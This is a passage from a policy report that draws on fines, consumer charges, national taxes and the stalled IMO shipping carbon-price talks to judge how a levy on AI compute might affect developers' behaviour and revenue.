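After the six centres introduced the fine, late pick-ups rose from roughly 5 per cent of the total to 11 per cent, and they stayed there when the fine ended. The fine more than doubled its own base, the opposite of base erosion, so it would have suited an owner who wanted income.

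Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and could not rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information. Until then, a parent who was often late risked some unknown penalty, perhaps losing the child's place. Once the owner responded with a small fine, parents had reason to think nothing worse would follow. They tried being late more often, found they were right, and still believed it after the fine was removed.

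The other, moral explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. This explains why more parents came late, but not why they kept doing so after the fine ended in week 16. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

The study is famous but small. Only six centres charged the fine, and the researchers followed them for just four weeks after it ended. The fine was also the same for a delay of 11 minutes as for an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a large enough one to reduce lateness.

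### Fines that reduced lateness

Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, got the opposite result when it began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups fell by about 40 per cent, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Officials had consulted parents beforehand, and they justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by the cost of lateness, which was only about €9,000 a year.

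Deschamps and Pénin think these features explain the difference from Haifa, which is plausible under either of the original explanations. Parents learned from the threat of exclusion that they could face worse than a fine, and were reminded by the talk about staff that lateness was still wrong. But the town introduced everything together, so nobody can tell which part worked. The figures also come from comparing one year with the next, and lateness was already rare in Asnières, at about 0.6 per cent of pick-ups.

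In an online survey based on the day-care story, respondents likewise said that a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their original answers when the fine ended. People may behave differently when they are actually stuck at work. In the *Fine as a Nudge* experiment, people were less willing to pay a fine and carry on when the fine was larger.

### Buying permission

Laboratory experiments can more clearly separate the effect of permission from the effect of price. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some owed the partner nothing for this, some a small sum and some a sum proportional to the extra work.

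On average, people did the same amount of work in all three groups. But participants who generally cared about others worked less when they could pay instead, while the more selfish ones worked more because failure now cost them something.

Kornhauser and colleagues then changed who received the payment. When it went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the participants who cared about others became more likely to do the work. They could no longer think of the payment as compensation that settled the matter. *Compensation and Incentives to Breach* reports a similar effect in an experiment where people needed a smaller reward to abandon a deal when a contract provided for damages.

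*Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024), a working paper, tested whether the timing of a payment matters. In an online game, 201 people could take money from another participant. In half of the 20 rounds, taking any amount cost a fixed 100 points, worth 50 pence. One group paid before deciding how much to take and the other paid afterwards.

Both charges made people take money less often. But those who did take money took more than in comparable rounds without a charge, even after Teixeira adjusted for the points they lost by paying. They also thought others would find taking a large amount more acceptable when there was a charge. In the group that paid afterwards, the larger amounts roughly offset the less frequent taking. In the group that paid first, the total taken fell because more people took nothing.

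A fixed charge like this resembles a licence fee for any training run above a certain size. Once a developer has paid it, making the run larger adds nothing to the fee. A levy on each unit of compute would rise with every addition, so Teixeira's results apply to it less directly.

### Five cents for a bag

The best evidence that a small charge can deter comes from charges for shopping bags. *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?* (Homonoff, 2018) examines a tax of five cents per disposable bag that Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced in January 2012. Because the tax was local, shoppers there could be compared with those in neighbouring Washington, DC, which had charged the same since 2010, and in Arlington County, Virginia, which had no tax. Earlier charges in Ireland and several other countries were nationwide, so researchers had no untaxed shoppers to compare.

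Observers stood at the exits of 16 supermarkets in the autumn of 2011 and again in February and March 2012, and recorded the bags of 16,251 shoppers. The share using at least one disposable bag moved as follows:

| Area | Before January 2012 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County (new tax) | 82% | 40% |
| Arlington (no tax) | 82% | 81% |
| Washington, DC (tax since 2010) | 45% | 46% |

The figures for Washington suggest that the tax's effect lasts at least two years. Shoppers showed no sign of treating five cents as permission to take more bags. Those who still used disposable bags took slightly fewer per trip.

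Some of the stores offered the same five cents as a bonus to customers who brought their own bag. The bonus made almost no difference. In stores without a tax, 82 per cent of shoppers used a disposable bag if the store offered the bonus and 84 per cent if it did not. This comparison is weaker, because the bonuses were already in place and different stores may attract different customers. But even if every shopper in the bonus stores would otherwise have taken a disposable bag, the bonus would have had less than half the effect of the tax.

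Homonoff's main explanation is loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. Suppose a shopper would give up eight cents to avoid bringing a bag. A five-cent bonus won't persuade her to bring one. But if she feels losses twice as strongly as gains, a five-cent tax feels like ten cents, so she brings a bag. Awareness explains much of the rest, since 98 per cent of the shoppers surveyed knew about the tax and only 52 per cent knew about the bonus. Shoppers' attitudes to bags and pollution don't seem to have changed, though Homonoff could not rule out some effect from social norms.

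### Taxes that buyers overlook

A charge has less effect when buyers do not notice it. Most American shops leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. *Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) reports an experiment in a Californian supermarket. For three weeks in 2006, extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants showed the full price, including 7.375 per cent tax. Sales of these products fell by about 8 per cent compared with similar products in the same store and with two other stores, although the total price had not changed.

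Chetty and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.59 for these products from earlier price changes, so a real price rise of 7.375 per cent would have cut sales by about 11.7 per cent. Showing shoppers the tax reduced sales by 65 per cent of that amount, so before that they had responded to the tax only about 35 per cent as strongly as to the price.

Hundreds of new tags might have put customers off for other reasons, as Chetty and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared two taxes on beer across American states from 1970 to 2003. An excise, which is already in the shelf price, reduced beer consumption by 0.87 per cent for each 1 per cent it added to the price. A sales tax reduced it by at most 0.20 per cent, or about 0.33 per cent after a correction for the other goods it covers. The difference was still there after three years. Most shoppers in a separate survey knew which goods were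 taxed, so they seem to have ignored the tax despite knowing about it.

A compute levy would reduce use more if customers noticed it. Suppose a government puts a 10 per cent levy on tokens and customers have a price elasticity of 1. They would buy about 9 per cent less if they noticed the whole levy, but only about 3 per cent less if they responded to it 35 per cent as strongly as to a price. A government that wanted steady income would therefore prefer to put the levy in the small print, while one that wanted restraint would put it in the advertised price.

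### What could carry over to AI developers

Much of the bag result depends on household habits. Shoppers took bags without thinking because they were free, and a charge of any size interrupted the habit. The alternative, a reusable bag, was also cheap and lasted a long time. Compute has never been free, and developers already think hard about what they pay for it. A 0.1 per cent levy would deter only purchases already within 0.1 per cent of not being worthwhile.

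Frontier developers are also unlikely to overlook a tax on a budget of tens of billions of dollars. Faivre and Cen note that firms already know how to file, pay and respond to taxes. But the researchers who start the experiments may never see the levy, even if the finance department does. Some companies charge their own departments an internal price for carbon emissions, and a developer could pass a compute levy on to its research teams in the same way. If it doesn't, the levy may affect how many chips the company orders without making its staff use them more carefully.

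The objection that a fee becomes a licence applies better to AI developers, because it does not depend on anyone being forgetful. It does require some restraint that a payment could weaken. Parents at the Haifa day-care centres felt they ought to be on time, but hardly anyone at an AI company feels guilty about buying chips, so a levy is unlikely to make developers buy more compute because they feel entitled to it. It could, however, weaken the care they take voluntarily, such as testing a model for another month. An executive who has paid for public inspectors might decide that looking for dangers is now the inspectors' job.

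At a low rate, even a slight sense of permission would outweigh the effect of the price. With an elasticity of 1, a 0.1 per cent levy cuts compute by 0.1 per cent. If the levy also led developers to do 1 per cent less safety testing, the risk would probably rise. The income for oversight would stay the same, so the change would not show up in the tax accounts. At a rate of 100 per cent or more, the price would probably matter far more than any sense of permission, so the possibility of such an effect is mainly an objection to the oversight fee.

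The information explanation may fit developers even better than it fits parents. Developers cannot currently be sure what a government would do if they trained something dangerous. If the government's only response to years of public alarm were a levy of 0.1 per cent, they might reasonably conclude that nothing stronger was coming. If the same levy paid for inspectors who could stop a training run, it would resemble the fine in Asnières, which was backed by the threat of exclusion. Developers could then take it as a sign that the government was worried and preparing to act. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes should complement other rules, not replace them, and the day-care studies give a further reason for this.

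The results from Kornhauser and colleagues are a problem for a levy on only a few companies. In a large population, careful people who relax and selfish people who improve may offset each other, but with five frontier developers, the outcome could depend on how one or two of them react. If the most careful company relaxed its standards because it had paid the levy, better behaviour by a less careful rival might not make up for it.

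No experiment has tested a compute levy on frontier developers, and a convincing one would be hard to run. There are too few developers to divide at random into groups, and charging only some of them would change which ones were ahead. The people in the experiments above were parents, shoppers and paid participants, who risked small sums, were not racing anyone and could not cause a disaster by paying and carrying on. A government could still look for a licence effect by recording how long each developer tests its models and how much it spends on safety, but it would have to start recording before the levy took effect.

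## What national taxes on behaviour did to their own revenue

Experiments with fines and charges usually last weeks or months, so they are a poor guide to what a government will collect over ten or twenty years. National taxes on behaviour, such as the five compared in the table, are a better guide. None of the five was introduced as a randomised experiment, and the evidence that the tax caused the change in behaviour is much stronger for some than for others.

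| Tax | Rate | Change in behaviour | Revenue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish levy on plastic bags | 15 cents a bag from 2002, 22 cents from 2007 | Use fell by about 90% | About €17 million a year | Before-and-after comparison |
| UK soft drinks levy | 18p or 24p a litre from 2018 | Drinks with over 8 g of sugar per 100 ml fell from 28% to 12% of litres bought | £327 million in 2024–25 | Before-and-after comparison, plus an estimate of the levy's own effect |
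| UK tobacco duty | Varies by product | Smoking is declining, and a ban will cover people born from 2009 | 0.2% of GDP in 2030–31, almost nothing by 2075–76 | Official projection |
| UK fuel duty | 52.95p a litre in 2025–26 | Drivers are switching to electric cars | £24 billion in 2025–26, close to nothing after 2045–46 | Official projection |
| Swedish tax on share trading | 1% of a trade from 1984, 2% from 1986 | By 1988, 39% of trading in large companies' shares took place abroad | Lower than the government had hoped | Comparisons over time and between types of share |

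### Ireland's plastic bags

Irish shops used to give away an estimated 1.2 billion plastic bags a year, according to an answer in Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2005). When the government was planning its levy, a survey found that shoppers would pay about 2.4 cents for a bag on average. The OECD reports that the government therefore chose 15 cents, more than six times as much. *The most popular tax in Europe* (Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira, 2007) found that bag use fell by about 90 per cent after the levy.

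If shoppers had kept taking 1.2 billion bags a year, the levy would have raised €180 million annually. A 90 per cent fall in use would cut that to €18 million. *Plastic Bag Levy in Ireland*, by Anastasio and Nix, puts the actual total for 2002 to 2013 at €200 million, or about €17 million a year. Almost all of the fall came at the start, and the levy then gave the government a small income for over a decade. That income was still more than the United States spends each year on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so even a levy that removes most of its own base can fund a small office.

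The effect weakened a little. Bag use began to rise again in 2006, so the government raised the charge to 22 cents. Bin liners also replaced some of the bags, and at least one Irish manufacturer sold many more of them once people had no free shopping bags for their rubbish. But the government's main concern was litter, and plastic bags' share of it fell more than bag use did, from an estimated 5 per cent in 2001 to 0.13 per cent in 2015.

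The levy covered the whole country at once, so there were no untaxed Irish shoppers to use as a comparison. But few other explanations could account for such a large and immediate fall, and Homonoff's study of the Maryland bag tax, which had untaxed neighbours, also found a large effect. Neither result can be turned into an elasticity for compute, because the bags had been free and the percentage rise in their price was therefore infinite.

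### Drinks just below the line

Britain's soft drinks levy charges manufacturers and importers by the litre, at a rate that depends on the drink's sugar content. From April 2018, they paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p a litre from 5 grams up to 8, and 24p a litre from 8 grams upwards. Cutting a drink's sugar from 5.1 grams to 4.9 therefore removed the whole 18p charge.

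Manufacturers changed their recipes to get under the line. Brogaard and Vyas (2026), in *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, used British households' shopping records to compare the years before and after the levy began:

| Sugar per 100 ml | Share of litres before | Share of litres after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4.5 g | 62% | 74% |
| 4.5–5 g | 2% | 10% |
| 5–8 g | 8% | 5% |
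| Over 8 g | 28% | 12% |

Economists call this bunching. The narrow band just below the threshold grew fivefold, far more than any other band. The figures probably understate the change, because the government announced the levy in 2016 and the "before" figures include any recipes that companies changed in the next two years.

Receipts from Britain's soft drinks levy fell short of the government's first forecasts. The British tax authority's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy statistics commentary 2026* (2026) puts them at £355 million in 2022–23, £338 million in 2023–24 and £327 million in 2024–25. About 97 per cent of what companies owe comes from the higher rate. If drinks with over 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml still made up 28 per cent of the market instead of 12, that rate would raise roughly £740 million a year instead of £317 million. The estimate is rough because the shopping records behind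 it include some exempt drinks, and some people would have moved to diet drinks even without the levy.

HMRC's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy Review* (2026) describes the levy as designed to encourage companies to change their recipes, and it did that well, though a finance ministry might see a shortfall in revenue. Brogaard and Vyas cite an estimate by Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp that the levy cut the calories people bought in soft drinks by about 18 per person per day. About 80 per cent of the cut came from new recipes and the rest from customers who switched drinks. This estimate is better evidence of the levy's effect than the shares in the table, which would also reflect any change in consumers' tastes.

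The government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams in January 2028 and start taxing sweetened milk drinks. Brogaard and Vyas simulated the results. With moderate switching between drinks, sugar from soft drinks would fall by 2.06 per cent if no manufacturer changed a recipe, but by only 1.14 per cent if manufacturers changed about two-thirds of the newly taxed drinks. The fall is smaller because manufacturers can avoid the tax on a drink just above the new threshold by removing a fraction of a gram of sugar. Its price then stays the same, so customers who would have moved to a diet drink have no reason to. The rates of switching are assumed, but the mechanism is simple enough to be believable.

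A compute levy with a threshold could have the same weakness. At $2 an hour for a chip, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $140 million. Suppose a 10 per cent levy applies to the whole cost of any run above that size. A developer that planned a run 5 per cent larger would owe $14.7 million. It could avoid the levy by cutting the run back to the threshold, which would also save $7 million in compute and produce almost the same model. If the levy applied only to the cost of operations above the threshold, the developer would owe $700,000 and have much less reason to cut the run.

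Bunching below the threshold would probably matter most for developers a little behind the frontier. A company whose next run is ten times the threshold could avoid the levy only by giving up the model it wants. Makers of the sweetest drinks have mostly kept their recipes and paid, and those drinks now provide nearly all the revenue. Brogaard and Vyas find that raising the charge on them by about 7p a litre would cut sugar by as much on average as the planned reforms, and by more among the households that buy the most.

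### Tobacco and petrol

Taxes on tobacco and petrol have raised far more money for far longer. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, expects fuel duty to raise £24 billion in 2025–26, about 0.8 per cent of national income (*Fuel duties*). Its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) forecasts that tobacco duty will raise 0.2 per cent of GDP in 2030–31. That share of today's economy is around £6 billion, or some eighteen times what the soft drinks levy raises.

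Smokers are addicted to nicotine, and most drivers have had no other practical way to get to work. Both groups have cut back over the years, but slowly. Even a ban takes decades to end tobacco revenue. From 2027, British shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, but existing adult smokers can still buy it. The Office for Budget Responsibility projects that receipts will be virtually zero by 2075–76, when the youngest legal buyers will be in their late sixties. This loss will not be made up by taxes on vaping, which are due to raise only about a tenth as much as tobacco duty in 2030–31.

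The projection does not separate the effect of the duty from the effects of the ban, health advice and changing fashion, so it does not help estimate how smokers respond to price. It is useful mainly as an example of a tax on a harmful habit that raises a lot of revenue for generations because it changes the habit slowly.

Fuel duty shows how a good substitute can reduce a tax's revenue. Electric cars rose from 0.5 per cent of new British car sales in 2017–18 to 13.6 per cent in 2021–22, repeatedly beating official forecasts, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Updated electric vehicle assumptions and their fiscal implications*. The OBR now expects fuel duty to fall to 0.1 per cent of GDP by about 2045–46 and to approach zero after that.

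Part of the fall in receipts so far comes from political decisions rather than from drivers buying less petrol. Ministers have cancelled or postponed every planned rise in fuel duty since 2011, and in 2022 they cut it by 5p a litre. The freezes have cost £120 billion, according to the official estimate in City AM's *Autumn Budget*. Over the longer term, the switch to electric cars matters much more than the rate of duty. If ministers froze the duty forever, receipts would fall to 0.1 per cent of GDP only about three years sooner.

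Most of the switch to electric cars had causes other than the duty. The cars improved, and the government offered grants and set 2035 as the date by which all new cars and vans must be zero-emission. Similarly, AI developers would find ways to train models with less compute even without a levy.

Britain plans to replace some of its lost fuel duty by taxing electric cars. From April 2028, their drivers will pay 3p a mile, which should raise £1.1 billion in 2028–29 and £1.9 billion by 2030–31, according to forecasts in Autocar's *Budget 2025*. Over the long term, the charge would replace only about a quarter of the lost duty, because the rate is about half what petrol drivers pay per mile and vans and lorries are exempt. It will also discourage the switch to electric cars that the government wants. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook November 2025* (2025) estimates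 that the charge will reduce electric car sales by about 440,000 over the forecast period, though other measures in the same budget should offset 320,000 of those lost sales.

### Share trading that left Stockholm

Of the five taxes, only Sweden's tax on share trading had roughly the two purposes that people now propose for a compute levy. The government needed money to reduce its deficit. Trade unions were also complaining that finance was unproductive and overpaid, and Barr and Sellin think in *Throwing sand in the gears* that the government probably wanted to reduce trading so that the sector would make less profit and draw in fewer resources.

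From January 1984, the buyer and the seller each paid 0.5 per cent of the value of a trade, and in July 1986 the Swedish government doubled both rates. The tax applied to the services of Swedish brokers, so a foreign investor could avoid it by buying Swedish shares through a broker in London.

Many investors avoided Sweden's tax on share trading. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) gives figures for a large group of American institutions. In 1987 they paid an average of 1.36 per cent in tax on buying and then selling Swedish shares, when the full rate was 2 per cent. By 1990, with the rate unchanged, they paid 0.26 per cent. The Swedish government had lost, on average, four-fifths of its revenue from each of these trades, yet foreign institutions seem to have traded Swedish shares almost as much as before.

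Swedish investors had fewer ways to avoid the tax. They had to set up a company or home abroad to use a foreign broker, and the government charged them for moving the money. Campbell and Froot conclude that these investors tended to trade less instead. So the tax discouraged trading by investors who couldn't easily avoid it, while other investors mostly moved their trading elsewhere.

Comparing unrestricted shares, which foreigners could own, with restricted shares, which were reserved for Swedes, makes this conclusion more convincing than a before-and-after figure would. In 1988, 47 per cent of trading in large companies' unrestricted shares took place in Stockholm, compared with 61 per cent for both kinds of shares combined. After the government repealed the tax in 1991, Stockholm's proportion of trading in unrestricted shares rose from 40 to 50 per cent within a year, while its proportion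 of all trading rose only from 52 to 56 per cent. Sweden also lifted its controls on moving capital abroad during these years, which made the tax easier to avoid and its effect harder to isolate.

Barr and Sellin cite an estimate by Lindgren and Westlund that cutting the tax from 2 to 1 per cent would have increased trading by 50 to 70 per cent. If so, the cut would have reduced revenue by 15 to 25 per cent. But trading kept leaving Stockholm until 1991, so the long-run response may have been larger.

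In 1989 the government extended the tax to bonds and other debt, charging each side of a trade at most 0.015 per cent. Annual turnover on the money market fell from about 1,750 billion kronor to 532 billion in a year, and the market for options on interest rates disappeared. Barr and Sellin attribute most of the fall to the tax. The rate was far below the 0.1 per cent that would pay for AI oversight, but dealers paid it on every trade, and a dealer may trade the same money many times a year for a tiny profit each time. A developer would pay a chip levy only once, when it bought the chip. An oversight fee would be more like the Swedish tax if the government charged it again each time a cloud company resold the computing.

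Disappointing revenue and concern that the tax made government borrowing more expensive helped to end the experiment. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that share prices became no less volatile, despite hopes that the tax would calm the market.

Britain has done better with a 0.5 per cent tax on share purchases. The tax applies when legal ownership of a British company's shares changes hands, so an investor who buys them in New York still owes it. Investors can still avoid it by using untaxed substitutes with similar returns, and they seem to trade somewhat less because of it. The Tax Policy Center's *Financial Transaction Taxes in Theory and Practice* gives design as one reason people see the British tax as more successful than the Swedish one.

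### Which of these compute resembles

In all five cases, revenue depended less on the size of the charge than on how easily people could avoid it. Irish shoppers could bring a bag from home, and drinks companies could use less sugar without losing customers. Foreign investors in Swedish shares only had to switch brokers. Smokers and drivers had no easy alternative, so they kept paying much heavier taxes. However, these are famous cases, and economists may be more likely to study taxes that had dramatic effects than taxes that simply raised money.

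For its first year or two, a levy on all compute would probably behave most like fuel duty before electric cars, because developers have long contracts and need chips for nearly everything they do. After that, better training methods could replace taxed compute faster than electric cars replace petrol. An old car can stay on the road for fifteen years, while a developer can use a better method in its next training run. But AI developers have so far spent the savings from better methods on more compute, whereas a driver who switches to an electric car stops buying petrol.

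If only one country charged the levy, Sweden would be the closest comparison. Renting a data centre abroad is harder than calling a London broker, because developers need power, chips and sometimes an export licence. But developers could still avoid a charge on the use of local data centres by going abroad, as Swedish traders avoided the charge on local brokers. A charge on every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained, would be closer to the British share tax, though it would miss models that a company keeps for its own use.

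For a compute levy with a threshold, the soft drinks levy is the best guide, partly because the companies that paid it had engineers, accountants and two years' notice. The bag levy is the least relevant because it put a price on something that had been free, which compute has never been.

One difference between frontier developers and all these taxpayers is that there are very few frontier developers. Millions of smokers will not quit in the same week, but if five developers each paid a fifth of a levy and one moved abroad, the government would lose 20 per cent of the revenue at once. Publishing the receipts could also be difficult. HMRC left two quarters out of one of its tables on soft drinks because the figures could have revealed confidential information about taxpayers, and AI developers would have much more interest than soft drinks companies in working out their rivals' numbers.

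AI developers could also gain far more from compute than drinks companies did from sugar. A drinks company that cut its sugar to avoid the levy could expect to keep most of its customers. A developer that cut its compute might think it was giving up the lead in the most valuable technology in the world, so it could keep buying at tax rates that would have ended sales of sugary drinks. That would help revenue but make a slowdown more expensive to achieve. We can't tell from the five taxes how much more expensive, because none of them applied to people in a race like this.

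Finally, the tax base for AI compute is growing much faster. If soft drink sales had tripled in the year the levy began, as OpenAI's compute budget is due to do in 2026, the higher rate would have raised 29 per cent more than it would have on the old sales, even with the share of high-sugar drinks down from 28 to 12 per cent. But growth protects a government's revenue only if it happens where the government can tax it. Sweden's financial sector was expanding rapidly when the share tax began, yet much of the trading still ended up in London.

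## International levies that tried to raise money and change behaviour

A company can avoid a national levy by moving, as investors avoided Sweden's tax by trading in London. A worldwide levy would prevent this, but states would have to agree on the rate, who collects the money and who spends it. They have done so for several small charges. The most ambitious worldwide plan, a charge on greenhouse gases from ships, won a vote in April 2025 but had not become law by early December 2026.

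### A price on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that writes the rules for international shipping, and each of its 176 members has one vote. In 2023 the members agreed to cut the industry's emissions to net zero by or around 2050. They still had to work out two measures, which Gabbatiss (2025) describes in *Q&A*. One would limit the emissions from ships' fuel. The other would put a price on emissions, both to encourage cuts and to raise money for climate action.

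The charge would have to be high to make shipowners switch to the cleanest fuels. In October 2026, ordinary fuel oil in Singapore cost $22.78 per gigajoule and sustainable methanol $48.47, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). Producing and burning a gigajoule of fuel oil emits about 93 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. If methanol caused none, a charge of about $275 per tonne of emissions would make the two fuels cost the same. A lower charge would mostly raise money from ships that kept burning oil, though it might persuade some owners to blend in biofuel or sail more slowly.

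### A flat levy or a charge on excess emissions

Before the IMO's members met in April 2025, more than 60 countries supported a flat levy on every tonne of emissions. So did the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents over 80 per cent of commercial ships. One of the drafts the members were working from, Bahamas et al.'s *Revised draft amendments to MARPOL Annex VI* (2024), put changing behaviour first. Its levy would help pay for rewards that made clean fuel cheaper and, "as a by-product", give a new IMO fund up to $2.5 billion a year for its first five years, partly to help developing countries cut emissions.

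Supporters of the flat levy proposed very different rates. The International Chamber of Shipping suggested starting at $20 a tonne and the EU $100, while Pacific island states wanted at least $150. Transport & Environment's *Impact of the IMO's draft Net Zero Framework* (2025), from a European campaign group, projects that shipping will emit about 842 million tonnes in 2030. A levy on all of that would raise $17 billion a year at $20 a tonne and $126 billion at $150.

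China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and other large developing countries opposed a levy. They backed a Chinese plan under which ships would pay only if their fuel exceeded an emissions limit, and could pay by buying credits from cleaner ships. Sixteen of its supporters warned that a flat levy would hurt developing countries' exports and food security. The UN's trade and development body had modelled the options for the IMO, and found that economic output would fall least with a fuel standard and a levy of $150 to $300 a tonne, if poor countries and small islands received money from the levy. Brazil called the results nonsensical.

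The flat levy may well have had enough votes to pass. But many of its supporters wanted a broader agreement, and the members settled on the Net-Zero Framework, a compromise based on a proposal from Singapore.

The framework sets two targets for a ship's emissions per unit of energy, measured against a baseline close to ordinary fuel oil. In 2028, the easier target is 4 per cent below the baseline and the harder one 17 per cent below. By 2035, they are 30 and 43 per cent below. An owner pays $380 for each tonne of emissions above the easier target and $100 for each tonne between the two targets. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net Zero Framework* notes that these prices would be fixed until 2030.

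Suppose a ship burns fuel at the baseline and emits 10,000 tonnes in 2028. It misses the easier target by 400 tonnes, which costs $152,000. The 1,300 tonnes between the two targets cost another $130,000. The total is $282,000, or about $28 per tonne emitted. The table compares this with the flat levies.

| Charge | Ship's bill | Saving per tonne avoided with cleaner fuel | Saving per tonne avoided by burning less of the same fuel |
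|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, $20 | $200,000 | $20 | $20 |
| Flat, $100 | $1,000,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Flat, $150 | $1,500,000 | $150 | $150 |
| Two-tier | $282,000 | $380 for the first 400 tonnes, then $100 for the next 1,300 | $28 |

The compromise therefore gives shipowners a strong reason to switch to cleaner fuel while keeping their bill close to that of the cheapest flat levy. Owners who went beyond the harder target would also earn credits to sell. But the charge gives owners little extra reason to save fuel by sailing more slowly, because the targets apply to emissions per unit of energy, not total emissions.

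In Tinbergen's terms, the two tiers are also two instruments, with the lower price mainly raising money and the higher one mainly changing behaviour. According to *GHG Fuel Intensity (GFI)*, by the Norwegian ship certifier DNV, an owner can meet the $100 charge only by paying the IMO's fund. An owner who owes the $380 charge can instead buy credits from a cleaner ship's owner, and none of that money goes to the fund. Transport & Environment therefore expects most of the fund's income, about $10 billion a year, to come from the $100 tier.

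The targets also protect the fund's income for a time as ships cut their emissions. An owner who only just meets the easier target still pays $100 a tonne on 13 per cent of the baseline emissions, in both 2028 and 2035. The income disappears only if ships meet the harder target, which keeps getting stricter.

Researchers at University College London (UCL), whose analysis Gabbatiss reports, thought the compromise would fall short on both aims. They expected it to cut emissions to only 10 per cent below 2008 levels by 2030, short of the IMO's goal of at least 20 per cent. They estimated the fund would initially raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year. Rewards for the cleanest fuels could cost $12 billion to $24 billion in the early 2030s, which might leave nothing for the training, infrastructure and help for vulnerable states that IMO (2025) also lists as uses of the fund.

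### Approval and adjournment

The American delegation left the April 2025 talks halfway through and called a carbon price "blatantly unfair". Saudi Arabia then demanded a vote, and the framework passed by 63 votes to 16. China, India, Brazil and the EU countries voted for it. Pacific island states were among the 25 that abstained, because they had wanted something stronger.

This vote approved the text, but the members still had to adopt it formally in October. In August, *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025) called the framework "a global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organization" and threatened to retaliate if other members failed to support the United States. By October the threats included sanctions, higher port fees and a ban on entering American ports.

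On 17 October, the members voted by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) reports that China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted for Saudi Arabia's motion to delay it. Japan, Greece and Cyprus, all major shipowning countries, went from supporting it to abstaining. Some Pacific island states defended the plan, though they had considered it too weak.

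Nobody can say how many of these votes changed because of the threats and how many because governments already doubted the plan. *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, attributes the failure to the charge rather than the limits on fuel. An industry source told AFP that shipping companies also doubted whether the IMO could manage such large sums. The Cato Institute's *The UN's Global Carbon Tax on Shipping*, which opposes the charge, points out that an income of $10 billion to $15 billion a year would be 170 to 260 times the IMO's regular budget.

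Zaritsky and Patrick (2026) argue in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* that the United States objects less to taxing shipping than to taxes that its own Treasury neither collects nor spends. They put the direct cost to Americans at about $15 a person each year by 2030, which is too little to explain the force of their government's objection. The government also had commercial reasons to object, since few American shipowners or fuel producers would earn the rewards. It wanted the rules to favour liquefied natural gas, of which the United States is the largest exporter.

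### What happened in 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the United States wanted rules that avoided mandates and did not restrict any type of fuel. The members met from late April to 1 May and, according to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*, mostly repeated their known positions. UCL counted their statements and found that a majority again accepted the framework as the basis for talks, as reported in Ammonia Energy Association's *MEPC84*.

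The talks since then have mostly been about the money. Japan proposed in September that shipowners pay for projects of their own choosing instead of paying into a fund. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* reports that other members firmly rejected this, and that observers thought at least two-thirds of them supported central pricing and collection. That is the share needed to adopt the framework, but the figure is an informal estimate, not the result of a vote.

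By late November, support for paying projects directly was growing. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites UCL's finding that most of the states that spoke still wanted two tiers and a central fund, while a minority, mainly oil producers, wanted a single target. Several delegations also argued that the pollution treaty the members planned to amend did not allow compulsory contributions.

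The United States softened its position on timing but not on money. It told the working group that it could accept rules starting in 2029 on certain conditions, according to informal accounts in Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026). It ruled out a carbon tax, any charge that consumers ended up paying and any fund run by the IMO, which the delegation reportedly said "is not the World Bank". It would accept a single target for fuel emissions, with a review by 2035.

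The members met again on 30 November, and the IMO soon dropped the day it had set aside for a vote on adoption. A coalition of 107 shipping organisations asked for a workable alternative that drew on the competing proposals. Schuler (2026) explains in *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay* that they feared different national and regional rules would cost them more than a single global one. Part of the industry had moved a long way since early 2025, when its main association was asking for a levy.

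By 3 December the members were heading for another year of talks. Schuler reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) that a revised proposal would reopen both the emissions targets and the two-tier charge, and delay the expected start from 2027 to 2029. The committee still had to approve this outcome on 4 December. Any substantial change to the text must then circulate for six months before the members can adopt it. Reopening the text could also revive the original dispute, because Fiji has proposed a flat levy if that happens, according to the trade site Sea and Job.

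The IMO's framework has raised no money so far. Low-carbon fuels make up less than 1 per cent of what ships burn, against the IMO's goal of at least 5 per cent by 2030. Expecting a charge can lead companies to change their investments before anyone pays it, but shipowners have been given three start dates and several possible prices, so they have a reason to wait.

### Levies that asked for less

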